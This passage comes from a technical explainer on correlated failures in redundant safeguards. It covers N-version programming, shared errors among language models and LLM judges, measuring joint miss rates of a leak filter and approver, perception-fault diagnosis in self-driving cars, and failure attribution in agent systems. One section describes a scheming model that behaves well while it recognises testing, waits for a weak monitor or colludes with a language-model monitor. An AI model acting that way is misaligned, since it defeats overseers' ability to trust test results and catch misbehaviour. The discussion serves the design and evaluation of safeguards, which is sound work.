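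Knight and Leveson's reply gives only their side of the dispute, but it answers the main objection. Better programming might well have produced fewer failures, but the remaining ones would not necessarily have been independent. The critics had a stronger point about scale, since these were small programs written by students. Knight and Leveson themselves said their result might not extend to other applications.

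They also didn't claim that redundancy was useless. On average, a single program failed about 700 times per million tests, and three programs voting together failed about 40 times. If the programs had failed independently, the three together would have failed about once. A company that assumed independence would have correctly expected an improvement but overestimated it by a factor of about 40.

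In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. They gave the 1986 specification to agents from five families, using 23 models and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. In a million further tests, two or more programs failed on the same test 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if their failures were independent. Many of the agents made the same geometrical mistake, drawing a circle through three points when the specification asked for the smallest circle containing them.

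Voting cut the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. Ron and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the method is useful, but one very bad program caused more than half of all the individual failures, and voting is good at removing the effect of a single outlier. If two of the three programs have the same fault, the third can't outvote them. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 68% never failed. The rest failed about 416 times each on average, roughly as often as a typical program with the shared mistake.

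### Language models that make the same mistakes

A company might ask several language models instead of one, hoping to get independent checks. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, measured how much this helps with programming. They collected solutions to 224 problems from twelve models, none of them among the strongest of 2026, and simulated votes among three or five solutions.

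The average solution was fully correct 88% of the time, and a vote among five raised this to 91%, which was 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have given. When all five solutions came from one model, the vote achieved only 24% of the improvement expected from independence. Changing the instructions made almost no difference, so a company that runs one model twice with different prompts should not count the two runs as two protections. Failures were also more strongly correlated on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, where a backup is most likely to be needed.

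*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models share more errors if they come from the same developer or use the same architecture. It also finds more shared errors among accurate models, whereas Nogueira and colleagues found that their stronger models failed in more distinctive ways. The two studies measured different things. The first counted how often two models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both are wrong, and the second counted how often two programs fail the same test. The company therefore has to test the particular pair of models it plans to use, because buying two excellent models does not reliably produce different failures.

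The records example could also use a language model as a judge, to decide whether a reply gives away private information. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied ten such judges and found an average correlation of 0.21 between their errors. The ten provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. A standard formula for n equally accurate judges gives the same result:

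n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

Here ρ is the correlation between any two judges' errors. At this level of correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth fewer than five independent ones.

A correlation of 0.21 sounds mild, but it matters a great deal for rare failures. If two filters each miss 1% of leaks and their errors have this correlation, they miss together with probability:

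0.01² + 0.21 × 0.01 × 0.99 ≈ 0.0022

That is 22 times the figure for independent filters. The judges in the study did a different job, so the calculation only illustrates the effect. The filter and the approver in the reworked leak budget have a similar correlation, about 0.23.

Components that use different kinds of model may still fail together. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with cheaper, faster models built for making decisions. The language models also made nearly all the errors that one of the decision models made confidently, and running the two kinds in sequence improved results only slightly. The study tested only two decision models and couldn't determine why the errors matched. Possible reasons include similar training and a tendency to read the marking criteria too literally. A system that looks for faults by comparing its components'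 outputs would also miss shared errors like these, because the outputs agree.

### Measuring joint failure

The company can measure how often the filter and the approver fail together by giving both the same cases and recording both results. It has to plant leaks for this, because a real leak that gets past both won't appear in ordinary records unless someone notices it and complains.

Suppose the company plants 1,000 leaks and shows every one to the approver, including those that the filter would have blocked. With the hard and easy cases above, the expected results are:

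| | Approver catches | Approver misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Filter catches | 898 | 92 |
| Filter misses | 2 | 8 |

To calculate how many joint failures to expect if two protections fail independently, Nogueira and colleagues multiply the two failure counts and divide by the number of tests. With 10 and 100 failures in 1,000 tests, the expected number is 10 × 100 / 1,000, or one. Eight joint failures would be clear evidence that the protections share a weakness, but would give only a rough estimate of the joint failure rate, which could plausibly be as low as 0.4% or as high as 1.5%.

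To support the budget, the company needs to show a joint miss rate below one in 1,000. By the 3/n rule, showing this with 95% confidence takes 3,000 planted leaks with no joint miss. That is ten times as many as the filter needed for its own test, but a computer can do most of the work. If the filter just meets its limit, it will stop about 2,970 of the leaks and leave about 30 for the approver. The approver would have reviewed the same number in a separate test, but these 30 are the ones the filter missed, so they include the hard cases on which the budget depends.

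If one leak gets past both protections, the company needs about 4,700 planted leaks in total, with no second joint miss. If the true joint miss rate is exactly one in 1,000, the company will see at least one joint miss in 3,000 trials about 95% of the time. The true rate therefore has to be well below the limit for the company to be reasonably sure of passing.

These numbers are reliable only if the planted leaks resemble real ones. Three thousand variations on one template may provide little more evidence than a single test. If the company knows what makes a leak hard to catch, it can plant more leaks of that kind, measure the joint miss rate separately for hard and easy leaks, and weight each result by how common that kind is among real leaks. The approver's working conditions must also be realistic. Someone who reviews 30 leaks in a morning will be far more alert than someone who sees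 one in a month, so the company should scatter the planted leaks through ordinary mail.

Direct measurement becomes impossible when the required failure rate is very low. Littlewood and colleagues give the example of the software that protects the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain. It was originally supposed to fail at most once in 10,000 demands, but the regulator accepted once in 1,000 after a later analysis showed that this would be tolerable. By the 3/n rule, the change reduces the number of tests that must be passed without a failure from 30,000 to 3,000. Critical systems in airliners are usually required to fail at most once in a billion hours. Showing that by testing would take three billion hours without a failure, or more than 340,000 years on one machine.

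Testing two components of modest reliability separately and multiplying their failure probabilities gives the probability that both fail only if the failures are independent. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that experiments can't justify this assumption at such low failure rates, and they don't find the other arguments for it strong enough. Confirming independence would require observing how often the components fail together, which is the measurement that assuming independence was meant to avoid.

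### When someone chooses the hard cases

All these estimates average over the cases that happen to arrive, but an attacker doesn't send average cases. In the reworked budget, the filter and the approver together miss 0.8% of all attempted leaks but 16% of the hard ones. If an attacker works out what makes a leak hard and can get the model to attempt one each time, the relevant miss rate is 16%. The probability that at least one of ten such attempts succeeds is then about 83%, if the attempts are independent and nobody reacts to the failed ones.

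The attacker can also learn from each attempt. If the filter is ordinary software, a wording that gets past it once will get past it every time. After that, only the approver can stop the leak, and in this example the approver misses four out of five hard leaks.

A scheming model, one that pretends to share its developers' aims while pursuing others, may behave well through all 3,000 trials and misbehave later if it can recognise a test. The 3/n rule assumes that behaviour follows the same pattern during and after testing, so the clean trials would be weak evidence about such a model. The model could also wait until it expects the monitor to be weak. If the monitor is itself a language model, the two might collude, which is one of the conditions on Dung and Mai's list. The monitor would then fail precisely when the model misbehaved, and its good record on accidental errors would be irrelevant.

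The company can still test for deliberate attacks by having people, or a second model told to smuggle records out, attack the filter and the approver together. Testing each separately could miss a message that is only slightly unusual for the filter but looks routine to the approver. The result depends on how skilled the testers are and how long they try, so it isn't a failure rate. For this hazard, the company should rely more on protections that don't depend on recognising a bad message, such as the database permission.

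## Detecting and locating faults by comparing components

If the camera detector in the vehicle example reports an empty road and the lidar detector reports a person on it, at least one of them is wrong. The car can discover this while driving, without knowing what is really on the road. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) develops a method for self-driving cars based on comparisons like this one. It separates fault detection (deciding whether anything is wrong) from fault identification (working out which part is wrong).

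Detecting a fault is easier than locating it, because a single disagreement between components can be enough to detect one. But the right response often depends on which component is at fault. If a car's lidar reports a person and its camera doesn't, the car should brake if the camera has missed someone, but not if the lidar has reported a person who isn't there. Knowing which component failed also helps afterwards, because designers can see which components fail most often and regulators can trace the cause of an accident.

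Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that sensor fusion can hide the effects of a degraded sensor without establishing which sensor is faulty or why. A car might then drive for weeks with two working detectors instead of three without anyone knowing it had lost a backup.

### Tests and syndromes

The method treats every component as a black box. An engineer lists the failure modes for each component and each output, for instance from an FMEA, and can add an "unknown" entry for anything the analysis left out. For example, a detector might miss an obstacle, report one that isn't there, or give a real one the wrong position or label.

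A diagnostic test is a run-time check that passes or fails. Its scope is the set of failure modes it checks. For example, a test might compare how many obstacles the camera and the lidar report in the area both can see. If the numbers differ, one of the two outputs is wrong, or the test has raised a false alarm. The results of all the tests form the syndrome.

Suppose the vehicle has three tests, one for each pair of detectors, and that a test fails whenever the two detectors disagree:

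| What is wrong | Camera and lidar | Camera and radar | Lidar and radar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Camera | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Lidar | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Radar | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Camera and radar, with different errors | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Camera and radar, with the same error | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| All three, with the same error | Pass | Pass | Pass |

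If the camera is faulty, the tests comparing it with the lidar and the radar both fail while the lidar and radar still agree, so the car can locate the fault. If all three tests fail, at least two detectors are faulty, but the car can't tell which ones from the tests.

When the camera and the radar make the same error, the syndrome is the same as for a lidar fault. Possenti and colleagues list condensation as a problem that can both blur optics and disturb radio signals. If condensation makes the camera and the radar miss a pedestrian whom the lidar detects, the diagnosis wrongly identifies the lidar as faulty because it disagrees with the other two. If the car then ignores the lidar, it loses its only correct report of the pedestrian.

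How often this happens depends on how often the camera and the radar fail together. The beta-factor model from the last section can illustrate this. Suppose each detector is wrong in one encounter in 100, the lidar fails independently, and the camera and the radar always make the same error when both are wrong. Then:

| Share of camera and radar faults with a common cause | How often the lidar is sound when the tests blame it |
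| --- | --- |
| 0% | 1% |
| 10% | 10% |
| 50% | 34% |

Recording more than "pass" or "fail" would remove some of this ambiguity. For example, if only the lidar reports a person, the camera and the radar may both have missed them, but that can't have happened if only the lidar reports nobody.

### Connecting the tests

Antonante and colleagues use a diagnostic graph that connects each failure mode to the tests that check for it. The graph can also include facts known in advance, for instance that a component is faulty if its output is wrong.

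Tests can compare outputs from different moments as well as from different components. One such test requires that an object labelled a cyclist with a probability above 0.7 keep that label with a probability above 0.6 for the next five frames. Uber's software would have repeatedly failed a similar test for every label as it changed its label for Elaine Herzberg in Tempe. The test wouldn't have required the right label, but it couldn't have shown which label was wrong.

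### How much a test result proves

An ideal test fails exactly when at least one failure mode in its scope is active. Antonante and colleagues call this a deterministic OR. Their "weak-OR" test behaves the same way, except that it may pass or fail when every failure mode in its scope is active. For example, if two classifiers trained on similar data give the same wrong label, comparing their outputs can't reveal the mistake. The table of syndromes above assumes tests of this kind. A "weaker-OR" test always passes when nothing is wrong, so a failure proves there is a fault, but it may also pass when something is wrong.

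Real tests also raise false alarms, so Antonante and colleagues add a probabilistic model called the noisy-OR. Let fᵢ be 1 if failure mode i is active and 0 if it isn't. Let dᵢ be the probability that the test detects failure mode i when it is active, and aᵢ the probability of a false alarm about it when it is inactive. Multiplying over all the failure modes in the test's scope gives:

P(test passes) = ∏ (1 − dᵢ)^fᵢ × (1 − aᵢ)^(1 − fᵢ)

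Suppose a test compares the camera and the lidar, with d = 0.9 and a = 0.02 for each:

| Faulty detectors | Probability that the test passes |
| --- | --- |
| Neither | 0.98 × 0.98 ≈ 96% |
| One | 0.1 × 0.98 ≈ 10% |
| Both | 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% |

In the noisy-OR model, a second fault gives the test another chance to fail, so a pass becomes less likely. But if both detectors make the same mistake, they agree, and a pass becomes almost certain. The model can't represent this, whatever detection rates the engineer chooses. The framework also accepts other probability models, so the engineer could set a separate probability for the case where both detectors are faulty. Estimating that probability would require examples of shared faults.

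### From a syndrome to a faulty component

The simplest of the paper's algorithms looks for the smallest set of faults that explains the syndrome. If both of the camera's tests fail and the third test passes, a camera fault is enough to explain the results. The other explanation, that the lidar and the radar are both wrong in the same way, requires two faults, so the algorithm chooses the camera. Choosing the smallest set is sensible when faults are rare and independent, but when the camera and the radar share a fault, the algorithm identifies the working lidar as faulty. Finding the smallest set can in principle take a very long time, but the systems that Antonante and colleagues consider have only tens or hundreds of failure modes, which standard optimisation software handles quickly.

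A factor graph uses probabilities instead of counting faults. For each combination of faults, it multiplies the prior probability of that combination by the probability of the observed test results given that combination. The algorithm then looks for the combination with the highest product. Suppose each detector has a prior fault probability of 1% and the tests have the detection and false-alarm rates above. If both of the camera's tests fail and the third passes, the probability that only the camera is faulty is 83%, and the probability that no detector is faulty and both failures are false alarms is 16%. If only one test fails, the probability that it is a false alarm is above 95%.

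The same calculation is badly wrong when the camera and the radar make the same error. It gives this explanation a probability below one in 10,000, because the noisy-OR treats two faulty detectors as very unlikely to agree. But if a tenth of their faults have a common cause, the probability in the earlier table is about one in 10.

The third approach trains a graph neural network, which passes numerical messages between connected parts of the diagnostic graph and learns to predict which failure modes are active. It needs examples with known faults but no explicit model of the tests. The factor graph in the study also learned its probabilities from such examples.

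### How many faults the tests can locate

The theory behind these guarantees comes from research on computers with many processors. In 1967, Preparata, Metze and Chien studied how such a computer could find faulty processors by having its processors test each other. In their model, a working processor always tests others correctly, while a faulty one may give any result. A system is t-diagnosable if its test results always identify every faulty processor, as long as no more than t are faulty.

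Locating two faults takes at least five processors. Suppose there are only four, A, B, C and D, and that C and D are faulty. When the processors test one another, A and B pass each other and fail C and D, but C and D could pass each other and fail A and B. The results would be the same if A and B were the faulty pair, so nobody could tell which pair to trust. A fifth processor breaks the tie, because the three sound processors agree with one another and outnumber the two faulty ones.

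*The Component Diagnosability of General Networks* (2021) states Dahbura and Masson's general rule that two possible sets of faulty processors can be told apart only if a processor outside both sets tests a processor that is in just one of them. The pairs {A, B} and {C, D} can't be told apart because no processor is outside both.

Locating t faults among n processors therefore requires:

n ≥ 2t + 1

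At least t others must also test each processor. Antonante, Spivak and Carlone (2020), in *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems*, illustrate this with five processors in a ring, where each tests only the next. If processor 1 is faulty, its test of processor 2 is worthless, and no other processor tests processor 2. The ring can therefore locate only one fault. If each processor instead tests the next two, the ten tests can locate any two faults. (This design also meets a further condition, which requires groups of processors to test enough processors outside the group.)

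Antonante and colleagues extend the theory to comparisons between detectors. Three detectors with weak-OR tests can locate one fault, and locating two takes at least five detectors. A manufacturer whose car has a camera, a lidar and a radar might try to reach five by adding two more cameras. The theorem holds even if faulty detectors agree with each other, but only while at most two of the five are faulty. If the three cameras use the same neural network and all miss the same pedestrian, the guarantee no longer applies, and the cameras outvote the lidar and the radar.

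The theory also assumes that working processors never make testing mistakes. *A Distributed System-level Diagnosis Model for the Implementation of Unreliable Failure Detectors* (2022) describes later work that drops this assumption. Dropping it is more realistic for a car, where two working detectors can disagree because their views differ slightly.

### The trial on Apollo

Antonante and colleagues tested their method in a simulator on version 7 of Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system. They monitored four components: the camera, lidar and radar detectors, and the software that fuses their outputs. They compared the outputs in each of the six pairs for three failure modes, making 18 tests that ran every 0.3 seconds.

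The ten scenarios included a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked truck, an overturned truck in the car's lane, and two turkeys that walk into the road. The researchers varied the weather and the time of day. The simulator recorded where every object really was, so the researchers could check each diagnosis.

They compared their algorithms with two simple rules. One rule blames everything in the scope of a failed test. The other ranks the components by reliability and blames the least reliable one in the scope. The accuracies on 165 test samples were:

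| Method | Identifying faults, overall | Identifying wrong outputs | Identifying faulty components | Detecting that a fault exists |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Factor graph | 93.3% | 96.7% | 83.0% | 76.7% |
| Best graph neural network | 92.8% | 96.5% | 82.0% | 76.7% |
| Blame the least reliable | 92.4% | 94.7% | 85.6% | 89.1% |
| Smallest set of faults | 91.1% | 93.7% | 83.2% | 89.1% |
| Blame everything | 84.9% | 89.1% | 72.1% | 89.1% |

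("Best" means the network with the highest overall identification accuracy. Another network reached 83.9% at detection.)

The factor graph was best at identifying wrong outputs, but its overall lead over the reliability ranking was less than one percentage point. The ranking was better at identifying faulty components. The factor graph did worse than either simple rule at detecting whether a fault existed, because it can classify a failed test as a false alarm. Antonante and colleagues therefore recommend the factor graph for identification and consider a simpler method sufficient for detection.

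The accuracy figures are also less impressive than they look, because most failure modes are inactive most of the time. Of the 1,980 output failure modes across the test samples, 146 were active (calculated from the published accuracy, precision and recall). A monitor that never reported a fault would therefore have been 92.6% accurate on outputs. The factor graph found 98 of the 146, missing about a third, and raised 17 false alarms.

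Combining each moment with the next helped reduce false alarms. The share of reported output faults that were real rose from about 90% to 97% for the best method. The factor graph's overall accuracy rose only slightly, from 93.3% to 93.6%.

The theoretical guarantees for the Apollo system depend on the quality of the tests. With ideal tests, it can always identify up to five active failure modes. With weak-OR tests, the limit is three, and with weaker-OR tests there is no guarantee. If a detector's output is wrong, the output and the detector each have an active failure mode, so two faulty detectors produce at least four, which exceeds the limit for weak-OR tests. The smallest-set algorithm in the trial assumed weaker-OR tests, so its results came with no guarantee.

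### Warning before a collision

In another scenario, which the algorithms hadn't seen in training, a deer crossed the road in front of the car. The radar detected it but the camera didn't, so the comparison failed and the factor graph correctly identified the camera's mistake. The alarm came 7.19 seconds before the collision, and the car, travelling at 8.43 metres per second, could have stopped in 1.4 seconds.

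In ten runs under different light and weather, the monitor gave an average of 7.54 seconds' warning and raised no false alarms. It only gave a warning, so preventing the collision would also have required a suitable response.

The scenario also included a shared failure. As the car came closer, the deer left the radar's view, and the camera and lidar both failed to detect it. Because their outputs matched, the tests passed and the alarm stopped. A car that braked only while the alarm was on would then have sped up again towards the deer. Antonante and colleagues suggest improving the test so that it doesn't treat an object as gone just because it has left a sensor's view.

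Computing time was not a problem. The factor graph took about 0.8 milliseconds, and every other method took less than five, except a deep graph neural network, which took about 20. The 0.3 seconds between tests matter more, since a car at 44 mph travels almost six metres in that time.

Antonante and colleagues also give a formula for how many mistakes to expect in future. With confidence 1 − δ, the average number of mistakes is at most:

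average in the samples + N × √(ln(2/δ) / 2m)

Here N is the number of failure modes and m is the number of samples. The factor graph made about 1.1 mistakes per sample. With 16 failure modes and 165 samples, the formula gives an upper limit of about 2.8 mistakes at 95% confidence. But the formula assumes that the samples are independent and come from the conditions the car will meet in use. Samples taken 0.3 seconds apart on the same simulated drive resemble each other, and ten scenarios designed to be difficult don't represent ordinary traffic, so a safety case for a real car couldn't rely on this limit.

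### What carries over from spacecraft and aircraft

A spacecraft may have no second sensor to compare with the first, because extra equipment adds cost. It can instead use analytical redundancy, which means comparing a sensor's reading with the reading expected from the spacecraft's motion and surroundings.

Han, Taheri and colleagues (2025), in *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems*, tested a version of this on a simulated spacecraft that navigated near an asteroid with a single camera. The monitor used six measurements of the camera's performance, such as how many known surface points it could find and how sharp they were. The researchers simulated 30 cases of each of three faults (excessive motion, a damaged lens and poor visibility) to learn how each fault affected the measurements.

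The monitor then updated the probability of each fault using Bayes' rule:

new probability of a fault ∝ old probability × P(measurements | that fault)

When the faults were severe, every method located them within 0.4 seconds, including a simple set of fixed thresholds. When they were mild, the only method that succeeded in every case was one which turned the spacecraft to get the view that would best distinguish the possible faults. A car has less freedom to do this, since swerving to get a better view of a pedestrian could be dangerous.

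Han and colleagues assume that only one fault is present at a time, so their method can't diagnose a shared failure. It also chooses from a fixed list of faults, so it would attribute an unlisted fault to whichever listed one looked most similar. As an example of the damage a perception fault can cause, they cite the Japanese lunar lander Resilience, which made a hard landing in June 2025 after its laser range finder gave wrong altitudes during the final descent.

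Aircraft often carry several copies of an important sensor, so if one of three airspeed probes becomes blocked, the other two can outvote it. But if ice blocks two probes in the same way, they can outvote the working probe, just as the camera and the radar can outvote the lidar. In conventional engineering, physics can often help with this problem. The aircraft's engine power, altitude and angle limit how fast it can be flying, so engineers can check the probes against an estimate that ice doesn't affect.

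The same kind of check works for some outputs of a learned detector. A pedestrian can't move ten metres between two frames, and an obstacle can't vanish from an open road. But no equation gives the correct label for an image. Rueß and Burton explain that engineers traditionally relied on models of how components fail and how their faults spread through the system, which becomes harder when both the component and its surroundings are so uncertain. In aviation, a European Union Aviation Safety Agency report cited in the 2020 paper by Antonante and colleagues used automatic landing as a case study and acknowledged the lack of standard methods for showing that such AI is trustworthy.

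### When detectors share training data

Where no physical check is available, the car has to compare one learned detector with another. Suppose the camera and lidar detectors both learned from recordings made by the same fleet, and the recordings contain very few people pushing bicycles. Both detectors might miss such a person even though they use different sensors, and the comparison would then find no fault. If the radar detected the person, the diagnosis would wrongly identify the radar as faulty.

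Engineers can look for shared sensor faults by creating them deliberately. *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) presents FADE, a tool that does this and checks whether the whole driving system still operates safely. Possenti and colleagues report that FADE can also inject faults with the same environmental cause into several sensors.

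Possenti and colleagues' toolkit, released in 2026, has 94 ways of corrupting recorded sensor data: 41 for cameras, 27 for lidar and 26 for radar. It labels every frame with the type of fault, its severity and the part it affects. These labels could be very useful for training and testing diagnostic methods, because existing datasets concentrate on bad weather and contain few hardware, calibration or software faults. Possenti and colleagues show examples of corrupted data but don't measure how well any method diagnoses the faults.

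Corrupting sensor data can imitate a dirty lens, but it doesn't reveal which people the detectors never learned to recognise. Comparing the detectors doesn't reveal them either, because all the detectors miss the same people. The engineer needs another source of truth, such as hand-labelled recordings or a simulator that records everyone's position. Later observations can also help. If a car detects a stationary person at 10 metres, the person was probably there when the car was 40 metres away, so the engineer can check which detectors missed them at that distance.

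In the records example, the agent and the output filter might both use the same language model. If the model doesn't recognise a paraphrased complaint as private information, the agent may send it and the filter may let it through, so comparing their judgements won't reveal the fault. Ordinary software could instead check whether the accounts the agent opened match the account of the person receiving the reply. A mismatch shows that something is wrong, but not whether the cause is the agent, its permissions or an error in the customer directory.

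## Tracing failures in systems of language-model agents

Suppose the company in the records example divides its support work among three agents. An intake agent reads the customer's message and opens a ticket, a lookup agent opens the account named on the ticket, and a writing agent drafts the reply. The output filter and the human approver then check the reply. A customer called Meyer complains that he received a stranger's statement, and the company has to work out which component to repair.

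Comparing components helps much less in a system of agents than in a car. A car's camera and lidar observe the same road at the same moment, but the agents do different jobs, so there is often no second output to check an agent's work against. Each agent also builds on what the others wrote. If the intake agent puts the wrong account number on the ticket, every later component will contain the same error, because they all take the number from the ticket.

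An ordinary program often stops with an error message where it fails. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) explains that an agent can instead fail silently, and that the consequences of an early bad decision may only become visible many steps later. A difference from an earlier successful run is also not necessarily an error, because agents output text and actions, and many different replies to one customer can be acceptable.

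### Naming the agent and the step

Researchers call this task failure attribution. Given the record of a failed run, a person or a program must name the responsible agent and the decisive step. To define the decisive step, imagine correcting one step, leaving everything before it unchanged, and letting the system continue. The decisive step t* is the earliest one whose correction would turn the failure into a success:

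t* = min{t : the run succeeds if step t is corrected}

The responsible agent is the one that acted at that step.

The Who&When benchmark, published in 2025, contains 184 failed runs in which human annotators marked the agent and the step responsible for the failure. CaptainAgent, which assembles a team of agents for each task, produced 126 of them, and Magentic-One, which has a fixed team, produced 58. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports that the CaptainAgent runs have at most ten turns, while the Magentic-One runs average 52 turns and have at most 130.

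In the original tests, language models searched these logs for the error in three ways: reading the whole log at once, reading one step at a time, or repeatedly choosing the half that seemed to contain the error. The highest accuracy was 53.5% for naming the agent responsible and 14.2% for naming the step.

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReCast*, report the best step-level results since. Their method passes the log through an open language model, records the model's internal activations at each step, and trains a smaller network to rank the steps. They compared it with several others, including CHIEF, which builds a graph of causes from the log:

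| Method | Correct step, CaptainAgent runs | Correct step, Magentic-One runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random choice | 16.4% | 5.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, whole log at once | 27.4% | 18.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, step by step | 32.0% | 19.0% |
| CHIEF | 39.8% | 24.1% |
| ReCast | 45.4% | 33.3% |

ReCast reached 91.4% on a newer benchmark, *Who&When Pro* (2026), whose 12,326 failures were made by exactly replaying the start of a successful run and then injecting one error, so the cause of each failure is known. But Jin and colleagues trained ReCast on other runs from the same benchmark, which contain the same kinds of injected error. GPT-5.6 Luna, which had no such training, reached 63.6%. A company investigating its own agents' natural mistakes should expect results closer to the Who&When figures.

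### What the log has to contain

Who&When records what each agent produced but not what it received. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) judged that developers could not reliably find the cause of the failure from such logs in at least 21% of the benchmark's cases. They built another benchmark, TraceElephant, with complete records of 220 failed runs. An attribution agent that could search the full record identified the right component in 65.9% of cases and the right step in 30.3%. Without the agents' inputs and the description of the system, its accuracy fell to about 54% for components and 17% for steps.

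The higher figures also depend on giving the attribution agent the correct answer to the original task. Without it, they fall to 59.1% and 26.1%.

The company's complaint shows why inputs matter. Its log of outputs looks like this:

| Step | Component | Output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Intake agent | Writes "identity confirmed, account 20418" on the ticket |
| 2 | Lookup agent | Opens account 20418 and fetches the latest statement |
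| 3 | Writing agent | Drafts a reply to Mr Meyer and attaches the statement |
| 4 | Output filter | Passes the reply, because the statement matches the account on the ticket |
| 5 | Approver | Releases the reply |

An investigator starts with the complaint and works backwards. The approver saw a reply to Mr Meyer with a statement that belonged to someone named Meyer. The filter, the writing agent and the lookup agent all relied on the ticket. An investigator who has only the outputs can trace the failure back to the words "identity confirmed", but can't tell where they came from.

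The intake agent's inputs and tool calls show what went wrong. The customer wrote from an address that wasn't in the directory, so the agent searched by surname. The search returned two customers, and the agent chose the first without asking which one had written.

If the directory had linked his address to the wrong account, the directory would need fixing, and blaming any agent would be a mistake. Such failures also occur in practice. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) set aside 12 of 100 failed runs because the agent's behaviour hadn't caused the failure.

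Chen and colleagues list most of the records an investigator needs. The company should add what the filter and the approver saw, and enough information to run the system again:

| What to log | What it shows in this case |
| --- | --- |
| Each agent's full input, including its instructions | Whether the customer gave an account number |
| Every tool call, with its arguments, result and status | That the search found two customers |
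| What the filter and the approver received and decided | Whether the approver could have noticed the mistake |
| Versions of the models, instructions, permissions, filter rules and directory | Which system produced the leak |
| The saved state of the system at each step | What would have happened if one step had been different |

Checking only the final answer misses many faults. In *BTS-AgentBench* (2026), such checks found every recorded fault in only 14 of 216 failed runs. In each of the other 202, records linking the source data, the tool calls and the agent's steps revealed at least one more fault. A log this complete also contains customers' private data, so the company has to restrict access to it as carefully as access to the accounts.

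### When several components could have prevented the failure

The leak would not have happened if the intake agent had asked for an account number, if the writing agent had noticed the wrong first name, or if the filter or the approver had stopped the reply. Each of these failures is a decisive error, and the definition picks the intake agent only because it acted first.

Chen and colleagues instead attribute a failure to the step where a later component misses the error, if that component had the job of catching it. Under this rule, the approver is responsible for the same leak if its duties include checking the customer's identity. Even with an agreed rule, their expert annotators didn't always choose the same step at first. Their agreement was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

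Some failures have no wrong step. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) covers runs in which the agent never made a necessary change to a database. In these runs, the failure is labeled by convention at the point where the agent gave up. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that the step that causes a failure is often not unique, so analysts can reasonably disagree about which step to label.

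One alternative is to divide the responsibility. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, restart a failed run many times from each step and count how often it succeeds. If V(t) is the chance of success after step t, the loss at that step is:

loss(t) = V(t − 1) − V(t)

For the leak, success means that no record reaches the wrong person. Suppose that with requests like this one, the intake agent confirms the wrong account once in 20 times. Suppose also that the writing agent then notices the mistake a quarter of the time, the filter never does, and the approver does so one time in five. (These figures are illustrative.)

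| After this step | Chance of no leak | Loss in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 97% | |
| Intake agent confirms the wrong account | 40% | 57 |
| Lookup agent opens it | 40% | 0 |
| Writing agent drafts the reply | 20% | 20 |
| Filter passes the reply | 20% | 0 |
| Approver releases the reply | 0% | 20 |

The intake agent's step accounts for most of the loss, which fits the investigator's conclusion. But the filter gets no share, although a better filter would have prevented the leak. Shen and colleagues measure each step against the agent's own average behaviour, so a component that always misses this kind of leak gets no share of the loss when it misses another. To find a filter with this flaw, the company has to change the filter's decision and see whether the outcome changes.

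### Testing a suspected cause by running it again

Shen and colleagues used their measurements to check the "first mistake" that language models pick out when they read a log. They ran a coding agent eight times on each of 150 programming tasks and chose 47 failed runs from tasks that the agent sometimes solved. They restarted these runs 15,576 times. Four models, including GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, then read the same logs and gave 162 labels for the first mistake.

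At 66% of the steps that the models labelled as mistakes, the measured chance of success didn't fall. Of the models' 188 answers, 26 were "no mistake" and only seven named the step with the largest drop. A human annotator did little better, with no drop at five of the ten labels that the researchers tested. Restarting the agent at a point chosen from the measurements raised its expected success from 44% to 57%, while restarting at a model's label slightly lowered it.

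Many of these estimates used only 16 restarts on each side of a label, so chance could hide a real drop of 10 or 20 percentage points. The runs also came from a single coding agent rather than a team of agents. Still, the finding is a serious problem for benchmarks that treat such labels as the truth, since a method can agree with the annotators without finding the cause of the failure.

*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) is a tool that tests a suspected step by keeping the earlier steps fixed, having the agent choose that step again, and measuring how the outcomes change. When several steps interact, it uses Shapley values, which average a step's contribution over the orders in which the steps could be added. The tool has so far been validated only on synthetic cases.

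Any such test assumes that the system has been restored to its earlier state. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, found that this is easy to get wrong. They saved 24 states of a test environment whose tools sometimes failed at random, and compared restored copies with the original run. The copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time.

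The snapshots had left out the position of the random-number generator. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved it, all 24 states matched. The final scores had been the same in every case, so checking only the scores would have missed the problem. The company should therefore first replay the run that leaked the statement, with nothing changed, and compare every step with the log. If a hosted model doesn't repeat its answers exactly, the company needs many runs with the change and many without it. It also has to use a disconnected mail server for these runs, or the investigation could leak the statement again.

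### Kinds of failure across many runs

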